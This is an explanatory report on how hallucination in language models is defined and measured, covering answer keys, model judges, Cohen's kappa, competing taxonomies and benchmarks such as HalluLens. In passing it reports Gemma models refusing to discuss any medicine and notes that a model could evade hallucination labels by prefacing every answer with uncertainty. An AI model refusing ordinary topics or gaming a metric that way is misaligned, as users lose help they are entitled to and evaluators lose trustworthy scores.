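# Ground truth for measuring hallucination: synthetic tasks and natural language compared

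## What a hallucination score compares

In research on language models, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the material the model had to work from. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Researchers and companies report how often a model hallucinates as a percentage, which they use to compare models or decide whether a fix has worked. To count false statements, they first have to establish what is true. A program can compute the exact answer to a multiplication, but for most ordinary text the answer has to come from a document, a short answer key, a human annotator or another model, and these can be mistaken, contradict one another or fail to cover the point.

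### From an output to a rate

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) give an example in which someone asks a model who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model's output is that Haruki Murakami won it for his novels about alienation and surrealism. Liu and colleagues split this output into two claims, that Murakami won and that he writes novels on those themes. A claim is a single statement that can be true, false or undetermined. Liu and colleagues then check each claim against a reference, in this case the official prize records. A reference can be anything used to check claims, such as a document, a database, an answer key or the state of a simulated world. The first claim is false because Jon Fosse won, and the second is true.

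A rule still has to turn those verdicts into a label, and researchers have considerable discretion in choosing it. Liu and colleagues label an output as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false, so this answer gives a hallucination rate of 100% (one output of one). Counting false claims instead gives the same answer a rate of 50% (one of two). A reader who divides the sentence more finely could find a third claim, that the prize was for those particular novels, and get 67% (two of three).

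The labels that a measurement treats as correct are its ground truth. The term sounds more authoritative than it should, because it covers labels of any origin. The procedure that assigns the labels, called the label source, may be an exact comparison of two strings, a person, or a judge, which in this field means a second language model instructed to decide whether an output is correct. Readers can't tell from the final percentage which source was used.

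The rule also has to cover abstentions, answers such as "I don't know" that assert nothing. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also ran a small survey of 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 thought that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. This gap matters in practice because a model that learns to say "I don't know" more often can score better under one paper's rule but not under another's.

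Test set designers also choose how much text each label covers. Some label a whole response, others each claim, and others a stretch of characters. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, shows that a single prediction by a detector can score from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, named entities or sentences. It concludes that a detector's score describes the detector and the test set together, and can't be transferred to another test set.

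This procedure still misses some errors. Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, repeats an example from a computer-written basketball report, which said that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Every claim matches the record, yet most readers will wrongly conclude that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would count this as a hallucination, but a checker that takes claims one at a time would not. He also objects that a yes/no label ignores severity, since a summary of a doctor's consultation that wrongly says the patient was vomiting is far more dangerous than one that wrongly says the patient's wife was.

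### Where the word came from

*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision around 2000, where it meant the useful invention of extra pixels to sharpen a blurred image. The word took on a negative sense in machine translation, where *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Later work in that field labelled hallucinations without using facts about the world. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compared translations before and after a small disturbance to the system, and counted a hallucination when the score for word overlap with a human translation fell from at least 20 to 3 or less. In summarisation, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez,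 Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied the word to any stretch of a summary that the input document does not support, true or not. By that standard, the year "2016" in a journalist's own summary of a BBC article was a hallucination because it was absent from the article, even though it was correct. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the word spread to medicine, law and the press, mostly for any false statement by a chatbot. Maleki and colleagues collected 333 records containing a definition and found no agreement among them. A "hallucination" may therefore be a failure of faithfulness (agreement with a given source) or of factuality (agreement with the world), and the older senses are still in use.

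### Three questions

How much trouble the reference causes depends heavily on what someone asks.

The answer to "What is 17 × 24?" is 408, which follows from the rules of arithmetic and is beyond dispute. A program can generate a million similar questions with their answers. Even so, an exact match, which accepts an output only if its text is identical to the answer key, can reject correct answers such as "Four hundred and eight" or "17 × 24 = 408". Instructions about format, or a few lines of code that extract the final number, fix most of these errors, but they don't check the working. If a model writes that 17 × 20 is 350, that 17 × 4 is 58, and that the total is therefore 408, its final answer matches the key even though the first two claims are false.

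"Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?" has an answer because an institution chose a winner and announced it. The name can't be computed, so the answer key is a record of that event, and whoever marks the answer has to trust the record. People may dispute whether Jon Fosse deserved the prize, but hardly anyone disputes that he won it. Before the announcement, the question had no correct answer. An exact match against "Jon Fosse" rejects "Fosse" and "the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse". A looser rule that accepts any output containing the surname also accepts "Murakami won, narrowly ahead of Fosse". Neither rule checks what else the output asserts, so a model could name the right man and invent his whole biography.

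The question "Is moderate drinking harmful?" poses a different problem, because official sources give different answers. At the request of Congress, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the evidence. It found with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers have lower overall mortality than people who have never drunk, and that moderate drinking is associated with a higher risk of breast cancer in women (Lowry, 2024, *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*). It could draw no conclusion about dementia. A second official report, for the same edition of the US dietary guidelines, found that even low amounts of alcohol raised the risk of death, according to Healio's *How safe is it to drink alcohol?* (2025). The World Health Organization's overview page, *Alcohol*, attaches some risk to any alcohol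 use and concludes that a universal threshold for low-risk drinking is difficult to define. The guidelines, which appeared in January 2026, dropped specific limits and advised people to drink less. AASLD (2026), the American association of liver specialists, criticised the omission of limits.

Competent reviewers who have read much the same literature could therefore dispute an answer here. Part of their disagreement is about evidence. The studies are mostly observational, people under-report what they drink, and "non-drinkers" often include former drinkers who stopped because they were ill (the National Academies committee excluded studies with that flaw). Part of it comes from the question, which leaves out how much people drink, what the drinking might harm, and whom the drinkers are compared with. The committee took "moderate" to mean up to two drinks a day for men and one for women,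 and compared moderate drinkers with people who had never drunk. A Swedish study of 81,598 adults, described in Hindustan Times' *Drinking more alcohol linked to lower death in new Swedish study*, instead compared moderate drinkers with people who drank very little, and found the moderate drinkers about a fifth less likely to die. The committee did answer the narrower question of whether women who drink moderately have a higher risk of breast cancer than women who never drink, and gave a degree of certainty for its answer.

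Exact-match scoring is close to useless on the original wording. A bare "yes" scores full marks if the key is "yes", but a careful answer that distinguishes cancer mortality from overall mortality scores nothing whether the key is "yes" or "no". The question is still disputed, so whoever wrote the key took a side, and agreement with that side will be reported as the model's accuracy.

### Two meanings of "synthetic"

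The obvious way to avoid this problem is to test models only where the first kind of answer is available. Researchers call much of that work synthetic, but they also use the word for something else.

In one sense, ground truth is the set of facts in a constructed world. Liu and colleagues recommend building tests from games, simulated databases and other environments whose facts a program fully specifies. For example, whether an agent in a game can see an object may depend on whether it picked up a lamp ten moves earlier. The program keeps track of the lamp, so nobody has to annotate anything. The model then answers or acts, and any errors it makes are its own. This report calls such a test a synthetic task.

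In its other sense, "synthetic" describes a text into which someone has deliberately written a mistake. Belikova and Rykov use the word for how errors got into a test set, and contrast synthetic errors with natural ones, which models make in the ordinary course of a task. Their examples include HADES, whose makers altered existing text, and FAVA-Bench, whose makers injected controlled factual errors. Such inserted errors are useful for testing detectors, because the tester knows where at least one mistake is and can choose how many of each type to include. They can't show how often a model errs, because the tester chose the number of errors. The labels may also be incomplete, since the altered sentence is certainly wrong but the rest of the text may contain mistakes that nobody planted. Belikova and Rykov warn that such data can carry traces of its construction, and that a detector that does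 well on it may not do well on the errors models really make.

The two senses of "synthetic" are easy to confuse. Belikova and Rykov's synthetic category includes FaithEval, in which models answer questions about deliberately contradictory or counterfactual passages. The passages are artificial, but the model under test makes its own mistakes. When a paper reports results on "synthetic hallucinations", readers need to know whether the tested model made the errors itself.

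### When the labeller is wrong

Outside constructed worlds, the source of the labels also makes mistakes. Suppose a judge flags claims as hallucinated, and we know the correct labels for a sample of claims. A false positive is a true claim that the judge flags, and a false negative is a hallucination that it doesn't flag. Prevalence, which matters more than one might expect, is the share of claims in the sample that are hallucinated.

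A judge that misses 20% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of true claims would produce these results on two invented samples of 1,000 claims each.

| | 50 hallucinated claims | 500 hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations flagged | 40 | 400 |
| Hallucinations missed (false negatives) | 10 | 100 |
| True claims flagged (false positives) | 95 | 50 |
| True claims passed | 855 | 450 |
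| Hallucination rate the judge reports | 13.5% | 45% |
| Agreement with the right labels | 89.5% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.70 |

In the first sample, the true rate is 5% but the judge reports 13.5%, because it wrongly flags a tenth of the true claims, and these outnumber the false claims it catches. Fewer than a third of its flags are right. It agrees with the correct labels on 89.5% of claims, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 95%.

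Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for this. It measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two labellers flagged claims independently at their own overall rates. In the first sample, the judge flags 13.5% of claims, and 5% are flagged in the right labels. The chance that both flag a claim is 0.135 × 0.05, and the chance that both pass it is 0.865 × 0.95, so the expected agreement is 0.8285. Kappa is then (0.895 − 0.8285) / (1 − 0.8285), or about 0.39. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so the judge that never flags anything gets 0. In the second sample, the same judge with the same error rates gets 0.70, purely because hallucinations are more common there.

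Kappa measures how well two sets of labels agree, and both sets can be wrong. Two annotators who share a misconception about alcohol, for instance, can agree perfectly. Kim and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.8 between the labels they get from roughly ten rephrasings of a question and the labels they get from all thirty. This is good evidence that ten rephrasings are enough for their procedure, but it doesn't show whether the answer key behind both sets of labels was correct.

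In a synthetic task this layer of error can disappear, since the program that generates the question also has the answer. Most of what people ask language models is closer to the Nobel question, and some of it is closer to the one about drinking. What can we infer from a model's or detector's score on thousands of correctly labeled questions like 17 × 24 about questions for which no such labels exist?

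## Two ways of classifying hallucinations

We can generalize from a score on one set of questions to another set only if both scores measure the same kind of error. Researchers classify hallucinations with two pairs of terms. "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe how a claim relates to a source, while "faithfulness" and "factuality" name what the claim should agree with. These are different distinctions, though researchers often treat them as roughly the same. The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed since 2020.

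### Misusing a document and going beyond it

Maynez and colleagues counted any unsupported part of a news summary as a hallucination, and classified hallucinations by where their material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms from the document. For example, one BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system's summary included the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but does not describe him as a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", although the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

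*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations by their logical relation to the source instead of their origin. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article says the US approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that says 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines doesn't mention China, a summary that adds that China has started clinical trials contains an extrinsic one.

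The change reclassifies some cases. The article about Goldsmith names Boris Johnson as the current mayor, which doesn't rule out that Khan held the office earlier. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is therefore intrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition and arguably extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition.

Both versions depend on what counts as the source. In summarisation, the source is the document, and in a computer-written sports report, it is the table of results. In a conversation, it may be the earlier turns, some background text, or both. For open question answering, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition, but most researchers took world knowledge as the source. If world knowledge is the source, any false answer about the world contradicts it and is intrinsic.

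### How many of the additions were true

The study by Maynez and colleagues is still the usual reference for how often extrinsic additions are true. They drew 500 articles from a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist. They added summaries by four different systems, which made 2,500 pairs of article and summary. Three annotators, trained in two pilot rounds, read each pair and labelled every stretch of the summary that the article didn't support as intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

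Between 63% and 72% of each system's summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination, and 17% to 20% contained an intrinsic one. The journalists' summaries contained intrinsic hallucinations less often (7.4%) but extrinsic ones more often (73.1%) than any system's.

In a second round, three annotators judged whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true, using the article, Wikipedia and Google. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Their detailed results imply that, across the four systems, about 6% of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination were true. The figure was about 10% for the best system, which started from a model already trained on a large body of general text.

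These percentages understate how many individual additions were true. The annotators judged whole summaries, and a summary counted as true only if all three agreed. A summary that correctly added "2016" but also invented a member of parliament would have counted as erroneous. The systems were also far weaker than current models, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to today's chatbots.

Nearly three-quarters of the journalists' summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these summaries were factual and didn't check whether they were true. If they were right, almost all of the journalists' extrinsic hallucinations were true, while almost all of the systems' were false. A reader could therefore infer very little about whether an addition was true from the label "extrinsic" alone. Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions when they were true and improved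 the summary, but noted that the field had reached no consensus on whether to accept them.

The annotators agreed less about support than about truth. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.67 to 0.73 when they sorted words into faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic, and 0.88 to 0.91 when they judged whether a summary was true. Sorting words into three groups is harder than giving one verdict on a sentence, which may explain much of the gap. It is also often unclear what a document supports. For example, an article may mention Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them. If a journalist's summary of that article says "President Obama", Maynez and colleagues treat the phrase as an intrinsic hallucination, although many readers would call it a fair inference.

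### Agreement with a source and agreement with the world

Chatbots often work without a source document, and most of their errors are about facts. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaced the older pair of categories with factuality and faithfulness.

Their factuality hallucinations include claims that conflict with known facts and claims that nobody can verify. One of their examples is a generated claim that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction, though there is no evidence that such an animal ever existed.

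Their faithfulness hallucinations include departures from the user's instructions, from the material the user supplied and from the model's own reasoning. In one example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris, which is true but isn't what the user asked for. In another, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. A count that mixes all three kinds is hard to interpret, so this report uses "faithfulness" in the much narrower sense of agreement with a source.

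Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, divide hallucinations into conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier output, and with established knowledge. To keep the standard clear, they count every claim that nobody can verify as a conflict with established knowledge. They admit that this is contentious, since an idea for a research paper can't be verified but may still be sensible.

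### Nine kinds of claim

Suppose a model receives this invented passage: "Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 2001. The company will still be in business in 2100." The founding year is wrong (it was 1998), and nobody can yet know whether the prediction is right. The table gives an example of each combination of a claim's relation to the passage and its truth in the world.

| Relation to the passage | True | False | Undetermined |
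|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Larry Page co-founded Google. | Google began in 2001. | Google will be in business in 2100. |
| Contradicted | Google began in 1998. | Google began in 2005. | Google will close for good by 2090. |
| Absent | Google has its headquarters in California. | Google has its headquarters in Oslo. | Google will have a million employees in 2100. |

Faithfulness depends only on a claim's row, and factuality only on its column. By Ji and colleagues' definitions, the claims in the "contradicted" row are intrinsic hallucinations and those in the "absent" row are extrinsic. A model that made all nine claims would make six faithfulness errors and three factual errors, with two claims (2005 and Oslo) counting as both. If claims that nobody can verify also count as factual errors, as Zhang and colleagues propose, there are six factual errors, and four claims count as both.

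In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025), the context gives 2001 as Google's founding year and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the context. That answer is bad if the task is to summarize the passage, but good if the user wants to know when Google began. The definition by Liu and colleagues includes a rule for which source takes precedence in such a conflict. A judge can also mistakenly mark 1998 as faithful because it is true.

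Hajji and colleagues use the example to object to the split between faithfulness and factuality. They argue that it confuses the origin of an error (misreading the input or ignorance of the world) with the criterion for calling it an error (consistency or correctness). They also claim that under this split any factually correct output counts as faithful.

That last claim is unfair to Huang and colleagues, whose scheme has a category for answers that conflict with the user's context and would put the answer 1998 there. The objection is stronger when researchers give each claim a single label. "Google began in 2005" both contradicts the passage and is false, so a scheme that makes annotators choose between faithfulness and factuality loses information. Two separate labels would solve this. The alternative that Hajji and colleagues prefer has a similar fault, since they describe intrinsic hallucinations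 by a criterion, contradiction of the input, but extrinsic ones by their origin, gaps in knowledge.

Hajji and colleagues do have a practical reason to separate types of error. They tested methods for detecting hallucinations on six openly available models. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question (ten in this study) and measures how much they differ in meaning. It worked well on extrinsic hallucinations but generally failed on intrinsic ones. That is plausible, because a model that answers from memory instead of from the passage may answer 1998 every time, leaving no variation to measure. A method that measures how much the model attends to the input while writing did better on intrinsic hallucinations. But the study used different datasets for the two types, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

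### How "extrinsic" came to mean the training data

Hajji and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that a model's training data doesn't support. They credit this sense to Ji and colleagues, whose survey actually defines the word by the source content. The meaning had shifted between those two papers, when Huang and colleagues described extrinsic hallucinations as outputs that nobody can verify from the source "or external knowledge bases". The year "2016" in the summary of the BBC article about Goldsmith is an extrinsic hallucination under the definitions of Maynez and colleagues and of Ji and colleagues. On the natural reading of Huang and colleagues' definition, it is no longer a hallucination, since an encyclopedia would confirm the year of the election.

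*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests developed at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, made the larger change. It presents its categories as a return to those in the survey by Ji and colleagues, adapted to language models, and three of its authors had also worked on that survey. In *HalluLens*, an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and this includes claims that the input merely fails to support, so "2016" is now intrinsic.

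The new categories overlap because Bang and colleagues also say that the input can neither support nor refute an extrinsic hallucination. An invented detail in a summary can therefore meet both definitions.

Other researchers haven't all adopted the new sense of "extrinsic". *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) both appeared after HalluLens but still define it by absence from the source. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines it as inconsistency with "training data or reality", which leaves unclear how to classify a claim that agrees with only one of them. An "extrinsic hallucination rate" in a recent paper may therefore be based on any of these definitions, and readers have to check which.

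### The case for keeping hallucination and factuality apart

Bang and colleagues changed the definition to separate hallucination from factuality altogether. Their main argument is that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define or controversial, while judging hallucination in their sense requires only the model's training data and input.

Bang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model whose training data ends in September 2023 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024 this was false, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. Bang and colleagues call the answer a failure of factuality and not a hallucination, since it agrees with everything the model could have learned. In the opposite case, a model reads a document that places the 2024 Olympics on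 Mars. If a user asks what the document says and the model answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

They also argue that the two problems need different remedies. A model that abstains when it is unsure will hallucinate less, but it won't know any more. Giving it access to up-to-date documents adds knowledge. They credit other researchers with similar arguments for distinguishing the two, including Augenstein and colleagues, whose 2024 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers factuality and fact-checking.

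They back up their worry about outside authorities with an analysis of TruthfulQA, a widely used test about popular misconceptions. They examined the answers from one large model that the standard scoring method had marked wrong, and concluded that more than 200, about a quarter of the test, could have been correct. In one case, recreational cannabis was illegal in every Asian country according to the answer key, but Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time after the test came out.

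Under this separation, however, a model can repeat a falsehood without hallucinating. Bang and colleagues don't count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Huang and colleagues give the example of the false belief that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, which models pick up because it appears so often in their training data. They call it a factuality hallucination, but under HalluLens it isn't a hallucination. A large model's training data also almost certainly supports both "yes" and "no" on whether moderate drinking is harmful, so neither answer could be a hallucination, however confidently the model gave it.

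This definition is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model made something up or repeated what it had read, but much less useful to someone deciding whether to believe the answer.

### Testing against training data that nobody can see

The definition also requires comparing a model's claims with its training data, which outsiders can rarely do. Companies seldom publish the full data, and even a complete copy would be too large to search for every statement that might support a claim. Bang and colleagues therefore used two substitutes. They treated Wikipedia as part of the training data, on the assumption that most advanced models had learned from it, and they invented names of nonexistent things that the data could not contain. They tested 13 models, mostly from 2024.

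In the first test, PreciseWikiQA, a language model writes 5,000 short questions and their answers from Wikipedia pages. It writes new ones for each evaluation so that developers can't train their models on them. In a sample, 97.2% of the generated answers were correct. A judge decides whether each tested model refused to answer and, if not, whether its answer was right. The judge was about 96% accurate on both decisions.

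OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B refused 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. Llama therefore has the lower hallucination rate, which leaves out refusals, but GPT-4o answered a larger share of all the questions correctly (53% against 32%). Bang and colleagues also count every refusal as an error, because they assume that all the answers were in the training data.

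LongWiki, a test with longer answers, splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia pages. On average, the pages supported 71% of the claims in a GPT-4o answer, compared with 38% for the weakest model.

The remaining test, NonExistentRefusal, consists of questions about things that don't exist. Some have names that mix real ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". Others are businesses, events and products that language models generated, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. On average over the two groups, Llama 3.1 405B treated 7% of these things as real, GPT-4o 42% and Mistral 7B 86%. All 13 models did worse on the first group. Google's Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so a low rate in that category doesn't show that they recognised the invented ones.

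For intrinsic hallucination, Bang and colleagues relied on three existing tests. On one of these, which uses summaries of news articles, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% in December 2024. Its rate is therefore 1.5% or 45%, depending on whether the source is in the prompt or has to be recalled from training, so it would be wrong to quote either number as "GPT-4o's hallucination rate".

PreciseWikiQA marks an answer as a hallucination if it disagrees with Wikipedia. But another page in the training data may support that answer, in which case it isn't a hallucination by Bang and colleagues' own definition. The test therefore measures agreement with Wikipedia, the kind of outside authority they wanted to avoid. They also found that it ranks models much like SimpleQA, a factuality test that takes about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia. Questions about invented names come closer to the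 definition, because no training text can describe a bookstore that doesn't exist. Their weak point is the check that the names are unused, which relies on databases and a web search.

### Which categories a program can reproduce exactly

Suppose a program generates a hundred fictional companies and stores a founder, a city and a founding year for each. It then writes a passage that reports some of these facts, changes a few and leaves out the rest. The program now has a list of what is true in the fictional world and a list of the claims in the passage.

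The program can then identify contradiction and absence exactly. If the passage gives 2001 as a company's founding year and the model answers 1998, the program finds the contradiction by comparing the two numbers. If the model names a city for a company whose city the passage leaves out, the program finds no entry for that company's city. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* uses the same idea, representing an input as the set of factual assertions it contains.

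A news article has no such set. It implies more than it states, and readers disagree about how much background knowledge they may use to fill the gaps, as the "President Obama" example shows. Natural text can therefore state a single date as clearly as a synthetic passage does, while trained annotators may still disagree about the sentence around it.

A program can also make claims undetermined by leaving a field blank, but its designer has to decide what a blank means. If a list of a company's founders is complete, a claim that someone else was a founder is false, but if the list may be incomplete, the claim is undetermined. In natural text nobody has made this decision, and a missing record may mean that something never happened or that nobody wrote it down.

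Measuring extrinsic hallucination exactly, as HalluLens defines it, requires control over all of the model's training data. Some researchers get this control by training small models from scratch on program-generated text. For a commercial model, exact measurement is possible only for claims about things an experimenter has just invented, and these tests show only how the model behaves when its training data contains nothing about the subject.

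Factuality is the hardest category to reproduce in synthetic tasks. Arithmetic causes no trouble, because 17 × 24 is 408 whatever text the model was given. Invented companies are harder, even though the program has a record of every fact about them. If the passage gives the wrong founding year and the model repeats it, the answer is false in the invented world, but the model could have given the right year only by luck. In the Google example, the model could contradict the passage and be right because it had learned about the real company in training. To create that situation with invented companies, an experimenter has to train the model on them first or let it look them up. The experimenter could instead write false passages about real companies, but then the answer key would again depend on records of the real world.

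## Truth relative to a stated reference

A program that invents companies can label claims about them exactly, but only after its designer has decided what the list of facts covers and what a missing entry means. Liu and colleagues argue that every hallucination score depends on decisions like these, including scores on natural text, where researchers often leave them unstated. Their definition has a separate part for each decision. They are nearly right that it covers all the earlier definitions, but their claim that hallucination is a fault in the model's internal picture of the world is harder to defend.

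### The parts of the definition

The definition starts from a reference world model, $W = (S, H, R)$, which formally describes what is true for the purposes of the task. $S$ is the set of states the world could be in, $H$ is the set of possible histories (instructions, earlier conversation, logs), and $R$ is a set of rules about which states and histories can occur together. In chess, a state is a position on the board, a history is the moves that led to it, and the rules exclude positions that those moves couldn't produce. "World model" usually means a system's learned picture of its surroundings, which may be wrong, whereas the reference world model is the correct version that the learned one should match.

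Three more parts connect $W$ to a particular input $x$. The view function $V$ picks out the part of $W$ that bears on the input, which in practice means what the model can see, such as a document in the prompt. The conflict policy $P$ is the rule for which source wins when sources disagree. The truth function $T_{W,P}(x, c)$ takes a claim $c$ and returns true, false or unknown. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in an output $y$, the output hallucinates if and only if

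$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{ such that } \ T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

One false claim is enough, and unknown claims don't count.

$V$ affects this formula only indirectly, because $P$ ranks the sources in view. A model that sees none of $W$ can therefore still hallucinate, for example by naming the wrong Nobel laureate from memory. It also doesn't matter whether the model could have known the right answer. Under this definition, the out-of-date answer about the Olympics that Bang and colleagues excused is a hallucination if $W$ is the world of December 2024, but not if $W$ is the world of September 2023. $V$ helps with diagnosis, since a model that never saw the right document needs a different remedy from one that misread it.

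### Where does Sherlock Holmes live?

Liu and colleagues open with an example in which a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he "is a fictional character and has no real address". They expect a researcher in summarisation to call this answer a hallucination and a researcher in open question answering to disagree.

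The definition gives one verdict when $W$ is the passage and $P$ makes the passage the only authority, and the other when $W$ is the real world and $P$ lets real-world facts override the passage.

| | The passage is the authority | The real world is the authority |
|---|---|---|
| "Holmes has no real address" | False | True |
| "Holmes is a fictional character" | Unknown | True |
| Verdict on the model's answer | Hallucination | No hallucination |
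| Verdict on "He lives at 221B Baker Street" | No hallucination | Hallucination |

The model's answer is the same in both columns, but the verdict changes. The obvious alternative answer, in the bottom row, gets the opposite verdicts, so neither answer is sure to pass unless the model is told which column applies. An answer that names its reference, such as "According to the passage, at 221B Baker Street", passes in both. Liu and colleagues recommend telling the model the conflict policy before testing it.

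Even with $W$ and $P$ fixed, someone has to interpret the words. "No real address" contradicts the passage if "real" means "any", but not if it means "outside the story".

### Four tasks in the same terms

Liu and colleagues work through four tasks that researchers usually treat separately, and describe each by its choice of $W$, $V$ and $P$.

| Task | Reference ($W$) | What the model sees ($V$) | Conflict policy ($P$) | A false claim |
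|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a news article | The article | The whole article | The article overrides everything else | TechCorp exceeded analysts' expectations (the article reports that it missed them) |
| Open question answering | Real-world facts | Only the question | The real world overrides the model's memory | Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize |
| Answering from retrieved documents | The documents and general knowledge | The retrieved documents | The documents override memory and the user's prompt | The capital of Freedonia is Freedstadt (a retrieved document describes the country as fictional) |
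| Using a web page | The page's current code | The page's code | The page overrides the instructions | The page has a Submit button (its buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel") |

In the web example, a user tells the model to click the Submit button on a payment form, and the model tries to click a button that isn't there. The action implies that the button exists, and Liu and colleagues count that as a claim. If the model had identified the two real buttons and clicked "Cancel", they would call that a planning error, because the model was right about what was on the page. Counting implied claims also covers the basketball report that Reiter described, since the sentence about Isaiah Thomas implies that he played for the Grizzlies. But annotators must then agree on what a sentence implies.

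The retrieval example shows how easily the reference can change unnoticed. The user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. A search returns an encyclopedia entry stating that Freedonia comes from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the capital false, because a fictional country has no real capital, but they mark the population unknown, because nobody knows it within the fiction. They judge the capital against the real world and the population against the world of the film. The full answer is a hallucination either way, but a model that gave only the population would not have been labeled as hallucinating.

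### Claims that escape the label

If a summary mentioned Chinese vaccine trials that its source article didn't, Ji and colleagues would call that an extrinsic hallucination. With the article as $W$, the truth function returns unknown for this claim, so the new definition doesn't count it as a hallucination. As it stands, then, the new definition doesn't cover all the earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues include such cases by stipulating, in the rules $R$ for their summarisation example, that the article is a complete description of the events. Anything the article leaves out then didn't happen, so the vaccine claim is false. But if an article about an election doesn't give the year, the same stipulation makes it false that the election took place in 2016, or in any other year, even though it must have taken place in one.

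It would be simpler to let the task determine whether unknown claims count as hallucinations. Ji and colleagues point out that people tolerate very little hallucination when a system describes a table of patient information, and for that task the formula could use "not true" instead of "false". Researchers already treat unknown claims differently. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* contains instructions telling a judge that a detail absent from the reference is not a hallucination unless the reference contradicts it. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual test set, defines hallucination as content that the reference doesn't support, so it would count a correct extra detail that the judge would accept.

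Not counting unknown claims as hallucinations also rewards inventions that nobody can check. A model that writes the biography of an obscure chemist can make up her school, husband and hobbies, and its hallucination rate is zero if $W$ records none of these.

Claims that are each unknown can still contradict each other. In Reiter's example, a summary of a medical consultation states both that the patient has no family history of bowel issues and that the patient's father had colon cancer. If the record doesn't cover the family, each statement is unknown by itself. At least one must be wrong, but checking them one at a time doesn't reveal the error. The truth function would have to evaluate the two statements jointly, and the definition applies it only to single, "atomic" claims.

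Hedged claims are also hard to label, because an annotator has to decide whether to keep the hedge. If a model writes "I think it may have been Murakami", the claim is false without the hedge, but with it the claim is about what the model thinks, which $W$ doesn't record. A statement such as "there is a 70% chance that Murakami won" is harder still, because one outcome can't refute it. It takes many such statements to find out whether the model is right about 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues accept that hedged and probabilistic claims may need their own rules. Kim and colleagues never count an answer that expresses uncertainty as a hallucination, even if it includes a wrong guess. This makes counting easier, but a model could avoid the label by beginning every answer with "I'm not sure, but".

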